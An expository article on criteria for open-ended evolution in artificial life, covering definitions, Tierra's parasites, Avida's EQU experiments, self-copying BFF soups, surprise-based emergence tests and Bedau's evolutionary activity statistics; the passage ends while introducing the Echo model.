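# Criteria for open-ended evolution, and whether designers can anticipate novelty in artificial systems

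## What open-ended evolution means, and three senses of "anticipated"

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptive forms instead of settling into a final or repeating state. The standard example is life on Earth. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, cite an estimate of about a trillion species of microbe alone, and most scientists assume that the processes behind this variety are still at work. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies life by building lifelike systems in software, robots and chemistry, have tried for decades to make systems that are as productive. But Taylor (2015) observed in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* that most such systems soon reach a state after which nothing qualitatively new appears.

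Researchers have proposed several criteria for open-ended evolution but disagree on them. The criteria also raise a question about what designers can anticipate. Designers write the rules by which the artificial organisms live, reproduce and die, so if something new then appears, it is not obvious in what sense they could have failed to foresee it.

### Evolution in a computer

An evolving program keeps a population of individuals. Each has a genotype, the inherited description, and a phenotype, the body or behaviour that the program produces from that description. The genotype might be a list of numbers, and the phenotype a simulated animal whose limbs have those lengths. Variation comes from copying genotypes with random errors or from mixing two of them. Selection is whatever causes some individuals to leave more copies than others. Often the designer supplies a fitness function, a rule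 that scores individuals and determines which ones reproduce. Other systems have no such rule, and individuals compete for memory or simulated food. Those that copy themselves successfully become common.

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child, is about the smallest working case. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) describes a program that starts from a random string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy unless it scores worse than the original. The fitness function, OneMax, counts the ones. The string is both genotype and phenotype.

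Suppose s bits are still zero. The chance that a given one of them flips while all the other bits stay as they are is 1/n · (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. The chance of an improvement at each step is therefore at least s/(en). With 100 bits, half of them still zero, that is about 18 per cent. When only one zero remains, the program needs about 270 steps on average to correct it. Adding up the waiting times gives a total of order n log n, and *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) gives the expected number of steps more exactly as e·n·ln n, plus a correction proportional to n and smaller terms. For 100 bits the leading term is about 1,250 steps.

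After that, the string stays all ones because the program rejects every altered copy. Copying, mutation and selection continue, but the string no longer changes. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) point out that "end" can mean a stopping point or an objective. The bit-string program has no stopping point, but it is effectively finished once it meets its objective. A roll of dice has no objective and soon stops. Artificial-life researchers are interested in processes that, like biological evolution, have neither kind of end.

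### Four families of definition

Banzhaf and colleagues sorted the definitions in the literature into four families. The most common equates open-endedness with the perpetual production of novelty. It comes largely from Taylor's 1999 doctoral thesis, which described a system whose components continue to evolve new forms "rather than grinding to a halt" at some optimal or stable position. A closely related family, which stems from the philosopher Mark Bedau, defines it as unbounded evolution, in which fitness has no maximum, with statistical measures of evolutionary activity as the test. The third requires novelty that makes the evolving individuals more complex. The fourth treats open-ended evolution as the essence of life. The ecologist Thomas Ray, for example, wrote that he would count a system as living if it could replicate itself and evolve in an open-ended way.

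These families overlap, and all of them rely on words that are hard to define. "Novelty" gives the most trouble because it is so easy to produce. If the bit-string program can add bits as well as flip them, and selection favours longer strings, then each string that sets a new record for length is a new adaptation, fitter than all its predecessors, and new ones can keep appearing until memory runs out. Alastair Channon used this example at a 2015 workshop on open-ended evolution in York, reported in Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, *Open-Ended Evolution*. The same difficulty arose in 2019, when Hintze presented a very simple evolving program that he claimed satisfied every requirement anyone had proposed. Taylor (2020) replied in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*. Packard and colleagues judged the diversity in Hintze's system trivial because its entities differed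 from one another but were statistically much alike, and were not new in geometry, dynamics or function.

A large number of possible types is not enough to make a system open-ended either. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry that requires the number of possible types to far exceed the number of individuals in any realistic population. The original 100-bit program meets this requirement, with about 10^30 possible strings, far more than any computer could hold at once, but it still stops changing after about a thousand steps.

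Adding growth of complexity to the definition would exclude too much. Bacteria have stayed simple compared with animals but have kept producing novelty, and those that come to live inside a larger organism can lose much of their complexity as they adapt. Channon also objected that this definition would prevent researchers from asking whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to rise, which is one of the more interesting questions about it.

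Banzhaf and colleagues conclude that continual novelty is necessary but not sufficient for open-endedness, while continual growth of complexity is sufficient but not necessary. The claim about complexity depends on how one measures it. If the measure is length, the ever-longer bit strings meet that criterion too. In their own proposal, they keep novelty and define it relative to a model of the system and the concepts used to build such models. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, still find "no full consensus" on a definition, with some authors accepting novelty as enough and others requiring complexity.

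The requirement that a system "keep" producing new forms needs interpretation, because no experiment lasts for ever and no computer or planet has unlimited room. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore distinguish systems that are open-ended in theory from those that are effectively so, which produce enough novelty for the purpose at hand. The York participants preferred "on-going" to "perpetual" for much the same reason. An experimenter can report only that some quantity rose without levelling off up to a certain time, and that a curve with no upper limit fits the data best. Richard Lenski's long-running laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli* meet that standard, because a power law, which has no upper limit, describes their gains in fitness better than a curve that flattens out.

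### Signs and conditions

Taylor and colleagues distinguish the observable hallmarks of open-ended evolution from the mechanisms that might produce it, which makes much of the disagreement about criteria easier to follow. Their hallmarks are ongoing new adaptations, new kinds of entity, and increasing complexity of individuals or of the interactions among them. A large population, a long run and a vast space of possible organisms are proposed conditions. Some things can be both a hallmark and a condition. For example, the first multicellular organisms, formed when single cells joined, were a striking novelty that also made many more possible.

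Checking for a sign of open-ended evolution requires knowing what to look for, but a designer can program in a condition for it without knowing what will result.

Taylor argues that the classic Darwinian ingredients of variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction are not enough for open-ended evolution, and cites sixty years of digital evolution as evidence. The five conditions he requires are individuals robust enough to survive until they reproduce; a medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions; parents able to produce offspring more complex than themselves; mutations that often lead from one viable individual to another; and a continuing drive for change, which typically comes from other evolving organisms. The fixed-length bit strings have excellent mutational pathways, since flipping a single bit can always improve an imperfect string.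 But their medium contains only strings of one length, and their drive for change ends once the score reaches its maximum. Taylor calls the five conditions necessary and, more boldly, sufficient. Sufficiency is hard to test because "practically unlimited" has no agreed threshold, and one can always say that a system that stalls didn't fully meet one of the conditions.

The Tokyo categories are a list of signs of open-ended evolution. Packard and colleagues drew them up around work presented at a 2018 workshop in Tokyo, as a simpler version of the York list. Their scheme defines open-ended evolution as the ongoing generation of any of four things: interesting new kinds of entities and interactions; the evolution of evolvability, meaning changes in a lineage's capacity to evolve further; major transitions, in which individuals that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger individual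 that reproduces as a whole; and semantic evolution, in which meanings shift, as with the tags that users attach to photographs on a website. The categories overlap, and Packard and colleagues expected others to replace them. They also conceded that "interesting" is vague and subjective. Researchers still use the scheme. For example, Channon (2024), in *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, offers a step-by-step test for the first category.

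In 2019 Packard and colleagues said that artificial-life models still had not matched the open-endedness of the biosphere. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) make a narrower claim in *Hash Chemistry*. They report that one model, Structural Cellular Hash Chemistry, has all the properties that researchers expect of a minimal open-ended system: continuous adaptation, unbounded growth in the size of replicating patterns, ecological interactions in space, a diverse population, and enough computational efficiency to run in practice. The model uses a grid, 100 by 100 cells in the main experiments, where each cell is empty or holds one of 1,000 types of element. Any connected patch of filled cells counts as an individual. The program repeatedly picks two patches and scores each with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a number with no evident pattern. It then copies the higher-scoring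 patch into the other's place, with some random deaths and mutations.

The result is a real advance on earlier models in the family, which had only some of these properties, but it is weaker evidence of open-endedness in the biological sense. Complexity is measured by the number of cells in a patch, which is open to the same doubt as the lengthening bit strings, and "unbounded" describes a trend over runs of 2,000 steps on a finite grid. In the model's favour, the average hash score in the population first rises and then falls as patches crowd together and interfere with one another, so the patches that survive are no longer simply those that the designers' formula scores highly.

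### Three senses of "anticipated"

Saying that Horiguchi and Sayama anticipated what their model produced could mean at least three different things. The labels below are not standard terms in the field, but arguments about novelty in machines easily go wrong without some such distinction.

An outcome is *allowed by the rules* if the system's rules can produce it, whether or not anyone knows this. It is *described in advance* if the designer already had a concept of that kind of thing, or wrote code to detect or reward it. It is *predicted* if the designer said beforehand that it would occur, or how likely it was.

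A kind of novelty counts as described in advance only if the code specifies that kind. Being rewarded by the fitness function is not enough, because nearly everything that evolves under it earns some reward. For example, a rule that scores simulated animals by the distance they travel describes distance travelled but not hopping, even if the winners hop.

The 100-bit program's result is anticipated in all three senses. The string of ones is a possible state, the fitness function ranks it highest, and anyone with the formula can estimate roughly when it will appear. In Structural Cellular Hash Chemistry, the particular patch that dominates the grid late in a run is anticipated only in the first sense. The rules allowed it from the start, as they allow every arrangement of the 1,000 element types. But nothing in the code singles it out, because the hash function scores all patches by the same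 procedure, with no built-in criterion for a good one. The designers also couldn't have found it by testing the candidates beforehand, since even a ten-cell patch in one fixed shape has 10^30 possible versions.

The same outcome can also be described more coarsely, as "a larger patch than before". The designers had that concept and recorded patch size throughout. They also had a reason to expect growth, since larger patches come in far more versions and so always offer some chance of a higher score. At this level, the designers had described the outcome in advance and, at least as a tendency, predicted it.

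More rarely, patches in the model abruptly enter runaway growth. Horiguchi and Sayama saw this only once in an experiment of about 1,800 runs on the small grid, and found that its occurrence depends on the size of the space. A designer who knows this can describe the transition and write code to detect it. But because the transition happens at random, the designer can predict at most its probability in any single run.

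For the criteria of open-endedness, the most important sense of "anticipated" is that someone described the outcome in advance. The York report calls an adaptation quantitatively new if it falls within a class of possibilities already determined by someone, and qualitatively new if it falls outside every such class. The report considers it clear that natural evolution produces qualitatively new adaptations, but much less clear that any of the artificial systems it considered did. Packard and colleagues describe the difficulty this creates for experimenters, who can gather statistics only on kinds of entity specified beforehand, which by definition exclude new kinds. Experimenters commonly get around this by defining an enormous space of possible entities and starting the population in a small part of it. The rules then already allow everything that evolves, but the system can look open-ended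 until it has filled the space.

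## Self-copying programs and the test of the designer's surprise

Thomas Ray's Tierra follows this plan: its rules allow an enormous number of organisms, and each run starts from a single one. Ray (1991) also wrote, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, that synthetic life should evolve structures or processes "not designed-in or preconceived by the creator". This makes the designer's foresight part of the criterion, since nothing Ray had described in advance would count.

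In his view, most simulations of evolution could not meet it. Their programmers list the possible genes beforehand, write the fitness function and leave the copying to the simulator. Ray's organisms are programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, with no outside rule to score them.

### A virtual computer and an ancestor of 80 instructions

Tierra's organisms consist of machine code, the elementary instructions a processor carries out one after another. They run on a virtual computer, which exists only as software inside a real one. The virtual computer stops them from spreading like viruses, and it let Ray choose the language they are written in. Real machine code is brittle, so almost any random change stops a program from working.

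Ray tried to reduce the brittleness with two ideas from molecular biology. He kept the language to 32 instructions, roughly the size of the genetic code, by leaving out numbers. Programs instead build numbers by flipping and shifting bits. He also made programs locate code in memory by pattern instead of by address. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when executed and serve as marks, written 0 and 1. When a program executes a jump followed by the marks 0001, the virtual computer searches outward in both directions for the complementary pattern, 1110, and continues from there.

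The memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own virtual processor, and the processors take turns. Only the owner of a block of memory can write to it, but any program can read and execute the code of any other.

Ray wrote the first organism, the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions, 48 of which are marks. It finds the marks at its beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of that size. It then calls its copying procedure, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time, and executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy its own processor. One round takes a little over 800 steps. Ray originally wrote the ancestor to debug the simulator, and gave it no ability except copying.

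Within about 400,000 steps, the ancestor's descendants fill most of the soup. Once memory is 80 per cent full, a routine Ray named the reaper starts removing programs. It keeps the programs in a queue, with newborns at the bottom, and always kills the one at the top. A program moves up a place when it executes an instruction that produces an error, and down a place when it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions. Badly flawed programs therefore die early, and the rest become more likely to die as they age.

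Most variation comes from random errors. The system flips a bit somewhere in the soup about once every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips a bit in a new copy about once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3 and 8 per cent of the ancestor's copies contain such an error. Instructions also occasionally execute incorrectly, for example by adding two instead of one.

### Parasites and their successors

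Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. The one Ray studied most closely is 45 instructions long and can arise from a single flipped bit. In the ancestor, the marks 1100 show where the copying procedure starts, and 1110 shows where the program ends. Flipping the third mark of 1100 turns it into 1110. A program with this error finds the false end first, calculates its length as 45, and copies only that much of itself. Its offspring has no copying procedure.

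When the offspring tries to call a copying procedure, the search for the pattern continues past the offspring's own boundary. If a complete program lies within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the offspring's processor starts running that neighbour's copying procedure. The procedure copies the program whose position and length are recorded in the processor running it. That program is the offspring, so the offspring reproduces as a parasite, using its host's code.

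This does not directly harm the host, but the shorter parasites compete strongly for space. As they multiply, hosts become scarce and many parasites find no copying procedure within range. Their failed calls count as errors, which move them towards the top of the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

In some runs, programs of 79 instructions took over, and parasites repeatedly failed to invade them. Ray tested this by placing a 45-instruction parasite between two such programs. The parasite's descendants soon died out, though the same parasite could coexist indefinitely with the ancestor. An account of Tierra in the archive of Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival, describes one mechanism of immunity. The immune host does not keep a record of its position and length after copying, so a parasite that runs the host's code loses its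 own record too. The host must measure itself again before each copy, which takes extra processor time.

Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally evaded the immunity. The successful one descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions replacing one. Ray could not say where the seven came from. He tested 14 other 51-instruction parasites, and none could invade.

Hyperparasites, which exploit parasites, appeared next. Ray's example has 80 instructions, 19 of which differ from the ancestor's. When a parasite calls the hyperparasite's copying procedure, the procedure jumps to the hyperparasite's own reproductive cycle instead of returning control. It also replaces the parasite's recorded position and length with the hyperparasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyperparasite.

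Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction, and the surviving programs were closely related. These populations evolved programs of 61 instructions that could copy themselves only next to others of their kind, because each relied on marks at the end of its neighbour to send execution back to its own beginning. Cheaters of 27 instructions then invaded by sitting between two cooperating programs and capturing the processor as it passed.

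One run also produced programs that measured themselves in a new way. They had lost the mark at their end, so they subtracted the position of their beginning from that of a mark in the middle and doubled the result.

### What Ray designed, and how the runs ended

Ray designed the language, the queues, the error rates and the open access to code that every parasite depends on. He also controlled selection on size by setting the time slices, since equal slices favour short programs and slices proportional to length favour no particular size. But he wrote no code that detected or rewarded parasites, immunity or cooperation.

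As an ecologist, Ray already had the concept of a parasite, so in general terms he had described this kind of thing in advance. But that concept doesn't specify a program that runs its neighbour's copying procedure, or one that finds its length by doubling the distance to its middle. And he says he did not predict even the general kinds. Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), a University of Delaware magazine article, quotes him as saying, "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types". This is strong evidence that rules can allow something their author does not foresee. However, it concerns only the early part of a run, and open-ended evolution has to continue.

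In Ray's longest runs, which lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions with selection neutral to program size, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion. Programs 400 to 800 instructions long then replaced them within one or two million executed instructions. Ray never saw these communities move to a substantially different range of sizes after that, although the dominant types kept changing within the new range. Two of the communities died out. In both, the genome had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same, so hardly any program could still copy itself accurately.

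In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish tested whether the growth in program length meant growth in complexity. He took the programs from a run of 6 billion instructions, set them against one another in pairs, and sorted them by behaviour into 26 types. For each type, he estimated how much of the code mattered by checking which changes left its behaviour the same. Program length rose from 80 to 526 instructions over the run, but complexity did not rise. In the ancestor, 62 of the 80 instructions could not change without altering its behaviour, compared with 28 of 397 in a program that appeared much later. By Standish's fullest measure, the ancestor, which Ray had written by hand, was the most complex of the 26 types.

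His result depends on defining behaviour by encounters between two programs, and he acknowledged that a much longer run might have turned out differently. Still, it is consistent with his general conclusion that Tierra and its successor Avida produce a rich variety at first but "ultimately peter out". The usual explanation is that the organisms soon exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment.

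In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor found another restriction in Tierra's design. The virtual operating system interprets the programs' instructions, and mutations cannot change how it does so, so the relation between genotype and phenotype cannot evolve. Taylor also argued that programs can interact in only limited ways, which restricts what they can invent, and he described the typical results as "more-of-the-same". That description seems to understate the novelty of the hyperparasites, but it fits the later stages of the long runs well.

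### Avida, where the designers named the target

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. Its organisms also copy themselves, but *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that experimenters can define computational tasks and give extra processor time to any program that performs them. The extra time lets the program reproduce faster. Designers can therefore choose which abilities they want to evolve without specifying how a program should perform the tasks.

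In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded programs for computing nine logical functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, EQU ("equals"), compares two strings of bits and outputs 1 wherever they agree. The only logical operation built into Avida's language was NAND, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. A program needs at least five NANDs to compute EQU, and must store and combine the intermediate results correctly. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a later Avida study, also measures each function's complexity by the smallest number of NANDs it requires.

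The ancestor could copy itself but could not perform any of the nine functions. EQU, the most complex of them, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU and not the eight simpler functions, and EQU evolved in none of them. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Selection could build the complex function from simpler ones only if the simpler ones were also rewarded.

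The populations took different routes to EQU, and no particular simpler function was essential. Some mutations along the way were harmful when they first appeared and became useful only in combination with later ones. A designer planning the route would probably have ruled those steps out.

In this experiment, the designers had described EQU in advance, but they could not predict whether it would evolve in a given population, where the chance was slightly under half, or what code would perform it. The control shows how much the result depended on their foresight, because the search failed without rewards for a graded set of functions. The designers also limited the rewards to nine functions, so a program that performs all nine cannot gain by performing another.

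Avida can still produce behaviour that nobody requested. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior in Digital Organisms* describes programs that evolved a way to count their own steps. The experiments were not about measuring distance, and the paper calls the result "initially a complete surprise".

### Soups with no ancestor

Tierra and Avida both start from a program that a person wrote to copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) also leaves out this hand-written program. Its main experiments start with 131,072 programs, each with 64 random bytes, in a language called BFF. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands that move two pointers along the program, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and form loops. The other values do nothing.

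In each round, or epoch, the system pairs the programs at random. It joins each pair end to end, runs the result as a single 128-byte program, and cuts it in half again. Because code and data share the same space, running a pair can rewrite both programs. The system never adds, removes or scores programs. Still, a program that copies itself over its partner becomes more common, and its copies do the same to their partners.

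Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected such takeovers by compressing the whole soup, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than a random one. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The researchers also used controls, with 1,000 runs each, to try to find out where the first copier came from.

| Condition | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
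| Random start, usual mutation | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random start, usual mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one hand-written copier | 128 | 22% |
| Random start, no mutation, fixed schedule of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |

A run of 128 epochs is long enough for a copier present at the start to spread, but leaves little time for a new one to form. The low figure in the second row therefore suggests that the initial random bytes seldom contain a copier. The last row shows that copiers can arise without mutation. From this, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

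Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this explanation in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). Their test could recognise a single self-copying program, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. In the ordinary soup, the first copier appeared after they had tested about 5 million programs. When they instead drew random programs one after another, with every byte value equally likely, it took 29 million. Drawing commands half the time reduced this to 450,000. It fell to 94,000 when they also favoured the byte value 64, which makes it easier to place the two pointers exactly one program apart.

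Drawing a whole new program changes far more bytes than one interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried gradual mutation at rates close to those in the soup. With one byte in 200 changing at each step, the best-tuned mutation needed 1.9 million programs, still fewer than the soup needed, while untuned mutation needed 950 million. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially powerful way to find a first copier, but the random methods that do better rely on the experimenters' knowledge of the language.

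Knierim and colleagues also tested whether copiers must be built from smaller copied pieces. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they did not take over the soup. The 2024 conclusion therefore holds for the spread of self-copying but not for its origin.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had reason to anticipate copying, even though it arose with no ancestor and no fitness function. They were looking for self-copying programs, and their language had commands that copy a byte. The choice of language mattered a great deal. In a version of another language, Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump, no copier appeared even after billions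 of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language.

The period after the takeover bears more directly on open-ended evolution, but there is little evidence about it. In soups that ran the instruction set of a real processor, the Z80, one generation of copiers often gave way to another that used a more efficient copying instruction. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call their evidence for growing complexity anecdotal. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* compares the soups with the self-reproducing number patterns that Nils Barricelli studied in the 1950s, and notes that the soups have a fixed interpreter, which is the restriction Taylor found in Tierra.

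### Lovelace, Turing and the emergence test

Ray's "I had no idea" suggests a simple criterion for novelty, which is whether a system surprises the person who built it. The argument about whether a machine can do this is much older than artificial life. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Later readers have usually taken her to mean that a machine does only what we order.

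In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replied that machines often took him by surprise. He admitted that this was largely because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what to expect. But the view that machines cannot surprise us, he argued, assumes that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also considered the objection that any surprise comes from a creative act by the observer and is no credit to the machine. He answered that the same would be true of a surprise from a person or a book.

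Lovelace's claim holds for Tierra in the sense that its processors only executed instructions that Ray had defined, so the rules allowed every parasite. But if her claim means that the person who gives the orders knows what will result from them, Tierra is a counterexample.

In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, turned surprise into an explicit test. They were worried that researchers were using the word "emergence" for anything striking. Their test has three conditions, with a designer and an observer who may be the same person:

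- Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in one language.
- Observation: the observer knows the design fully, but describes the behaviour of the whole running system in another language.
- Surprise: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One of their examples is Langton's ant, which moves around a grid of black and white squares, repainting each square it lands on and turning left or right according to the square's colour. After thousands of apparently disorderly moves, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip that continues indefinitely. The design language describes single moves, while the observation language describes highways. The ant passes the test because nobody would guess the highway from the rules for single moves. A robot that follows walls because its designer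 gave it two behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, fails because an observer who knows those behaviours can easily work out the result.

Tierra, which is not one of their four cases, plainly satisfies the first two conditions. Its design language covers instructions, marks, time slices and the reaper, while its observation language is that of ecology, with hosts, parasites and immunity. Ray knew the design completely and was still surprised, so Tierra passed the test in 1991.

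Whether Tierra still passes the test of surprise depends on the case. Parasites are mostly no longer surprising to anyone who has followed how one flipped bit led to a program of 45 instructions. The 51-instruction parasite is harder to explain. Ray saw that it overcame the immunity, but he didn't know where its seven new instructions had come from and didn't explain how they helped.

### Does surprise measure only ignorance?

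One objection to the test is that surprise depends on the observer. A careless designer is surprised more often than a careful one, and a system could stop counting as emergent merely because people get used to it. Ronald and colleagues accept part of this objection. Simulated birds that steer by three simple rules passed the test in 1987, when researchers first reported that they moved like a real flock. By 1999 the technique was so common in computer graphics that Ronald and colleagues thought it might no longer pass, although the rules had not changed. They concluded that a diagnosis of emergence depends on how sophisticated the observer is.

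They answer the rest of the objection in two ways. First, the observer must know the design fully, so surprise that comes from not knowing the rules doesn't count. Second, the test depends less on whether the observer is startled than on how quickly the surprise fades, which reflects how much work it takes to explain the behaviour from the rules. They don't claim that the test is rigorous, and they compare it with Turing's test for intelligence, which also relies on a human judge. They also suggest that observers could write down their expectations beforehand. This would help with cases like Tierra, where Ray's remark that he had no idea comes from an interview after the event.

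Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, take the second answer further. They imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear rubbish from an office floor. The robot works as expected, but the engineer cannot explain how its sensors and motors produce the result. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" and contrast it with "surprising surprise", which takes the observer completely aback. EQU in Avida fits the first description, and Tierra's parasites fit the second for Ray. They conclude that makers should test an evolved device much more rigorously than a conventional one, because no theory sets limits on what it will do.

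These answers support surprise as a measure of how hard a system is to understand, but it still has serious faults as a criterion for open-ended evolution. How long surprise lasts depends on how hard the behaviour is to explain, so an old behaviour that nobody can explain scores higher than a new one that someone quickly explains. Observers also differ, which is why some later definitions replace the human observer with a predictive model whose errors can be measured. Finally, the test applies to a single behaviour, so Langton's ant passes by settling into a pattern that repeats for ever, whereas open-endedness requires new kinds of behaviour to keep appearing.

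## Measuring open-endedness by evolutionary activity

Evolutionary activity statistics, which Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed in 1992, count how long new things last instead of relying on an observer's surprise. A mutation that helps its carriers tends to stay in the population, while a harmful one soon disappears. An experimenter can therefore look for adaptation by recording what is present at each moment, without knowing what any of it does.

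### Counting what persists

The experimenter first decides what to count. The units, called components, can be genes, whole genotypes or taxonomic families, which are groups of related species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one at every time step when the component is present. From these counters, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, calculate the following quantities at each time t:

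- Activity of component i: aᵢ(t) = the number of steps so far at which i was present, or 0 if i is absent at t.
- Diversity: D(t) = the number of components with aᵢ(t) > 0.
- Total cumulative activity: A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), summed over all components.
- Mean cumulative activity: Ā(t) = A(t) / D(t).
- New activity: Aₙₑw(t) = Σ aᵢ(t) / D(t), summed only over components whose activity lies between two limits, a₀ and a₁.

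Components in the narrow band between the two limits have lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful, but are still fairly new.

Suppose a population contains three genotypes over six steps, and the band runs from 3 to 4. Genotype X is present throughout, Y from step 2 to 4, and Z from step 4 onwards.

| Step | X | Y | Z | Diversity | Total | Mean | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
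| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

At step 4 the counters add up to 8, a mean of about 2.7 across the three genotypes. X and Y are both in the band, so new activity is (4 + 3)/3, or about 2.3. Y then dies out and its activity no longer counts, so the total drops to 7 even though X and Z have each gained a point. At step 6, Z enters the band and new activity becomes positive again.

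Growth in total activity is not enough to show continuing evolution. If a single component survived forever and nothing else appeared, the total would still rise by one at every step. Bedau and colleagues therefore also require new activity to stay positive.

### The neutral shadow and the three classes

Genotypes can also persist by luck. To measure the activity due to luck, Bedau and colleagues run a neutral shadow, a copy of the system in which selection is random. Whenever an organism is born or dies in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population reproduces or dies as well. The mutation rate is the same in both. Since adaptation doesn't affect which genotypes survive in the shadow, the experimenter subtracts the shadow's activity from that of the real run and treats the remainder as adaptive.

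The shadow also helps to set the band for new activity. Selection preserves good genotypes in the real run, so high counts are more common there than in the shadow, and low counts are less common. Bedau and colleagues place the band around the count that is equally common in both. In one of their runs that count was 210,000 steps, and the band ran from 170,000 to 250,000.

They then sort evolving systems into three classes, according to the long-term trends that remain after this correction.

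| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2: bounded adaptive activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |

In class 3, total activity grows without limit because it is the product of diversity and mean activity, and diversity keeps growing.

A quantity is "unbounded" here if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not shrink towards zero as time goes to infinity. This is stricter than having no ceiling. A quantity that grows with the square root of time eventually passes every limit, but it counts as bounded because this ratio shrinks towards zero. In practice, researchers judge whether a quantity is unbounded from the shape of its curve over time.

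### Three simulations and the fossil record

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) applied an earlier version of the statistics, which did not include new activity, to two simple models and to fossil data.

Evita is a simplified relative of Tierra in which programs copy themselves on a grid of 40 by 40 cells. They cannot run one another's code, so a program can do better only by copying itself faster. In the Bugs model, agents feed on 50 three-by-three blocks of food. An agent's genotype is a table that gives a movement for each pattern of food the agent can sense, and there are more than 10^31 possible tables. All the agents on a block typically follow the same short cycle of jumps. Evolution lengthens the cycle, which lets more agents share the block, but a block of nine cells allows at most nine steps.

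In an Evita run of roughly 200,000 steps, most of the gains in copying speed came at the very beginning. In a Bugs run of a million steps, at least three major innovations appeared in the first fifth. Both populations then drifted among genotypes that worked equally well, and none of the statistics showed a long-term trend. Activity was far higher than in the neutral versions, so selection was still preserving good genotypes, but there were no improvements left to find.

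For the biosphere, Bedau and colleagues used two published fossil compilations, Benton's list of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and Sepkoski's list of 3,358 families of marine animals. They counted each family as present from its first to its last known appearance. From the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, diversity and total activity rose faster than linearly in both data sets, despite several mass extinctions. Mean activity rose until the Permian period and then showed no further trend.

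Evita and Bugs allow almost no interaction between organisms, so they might have been unfair comparisons. Bedau and colleagues predicted that richer models would also fail, and in 1998 they tested one, John Holland's Echo. Echo's agents can fight, trade and mate, and they collect the resources they need to copy themselves. Each agent has tags that other agents can read and conditions that are hidden from them. How two agents interact depends on how well one's tags match the other's conditions. Like Tierra, Echo has no separate fitness function.

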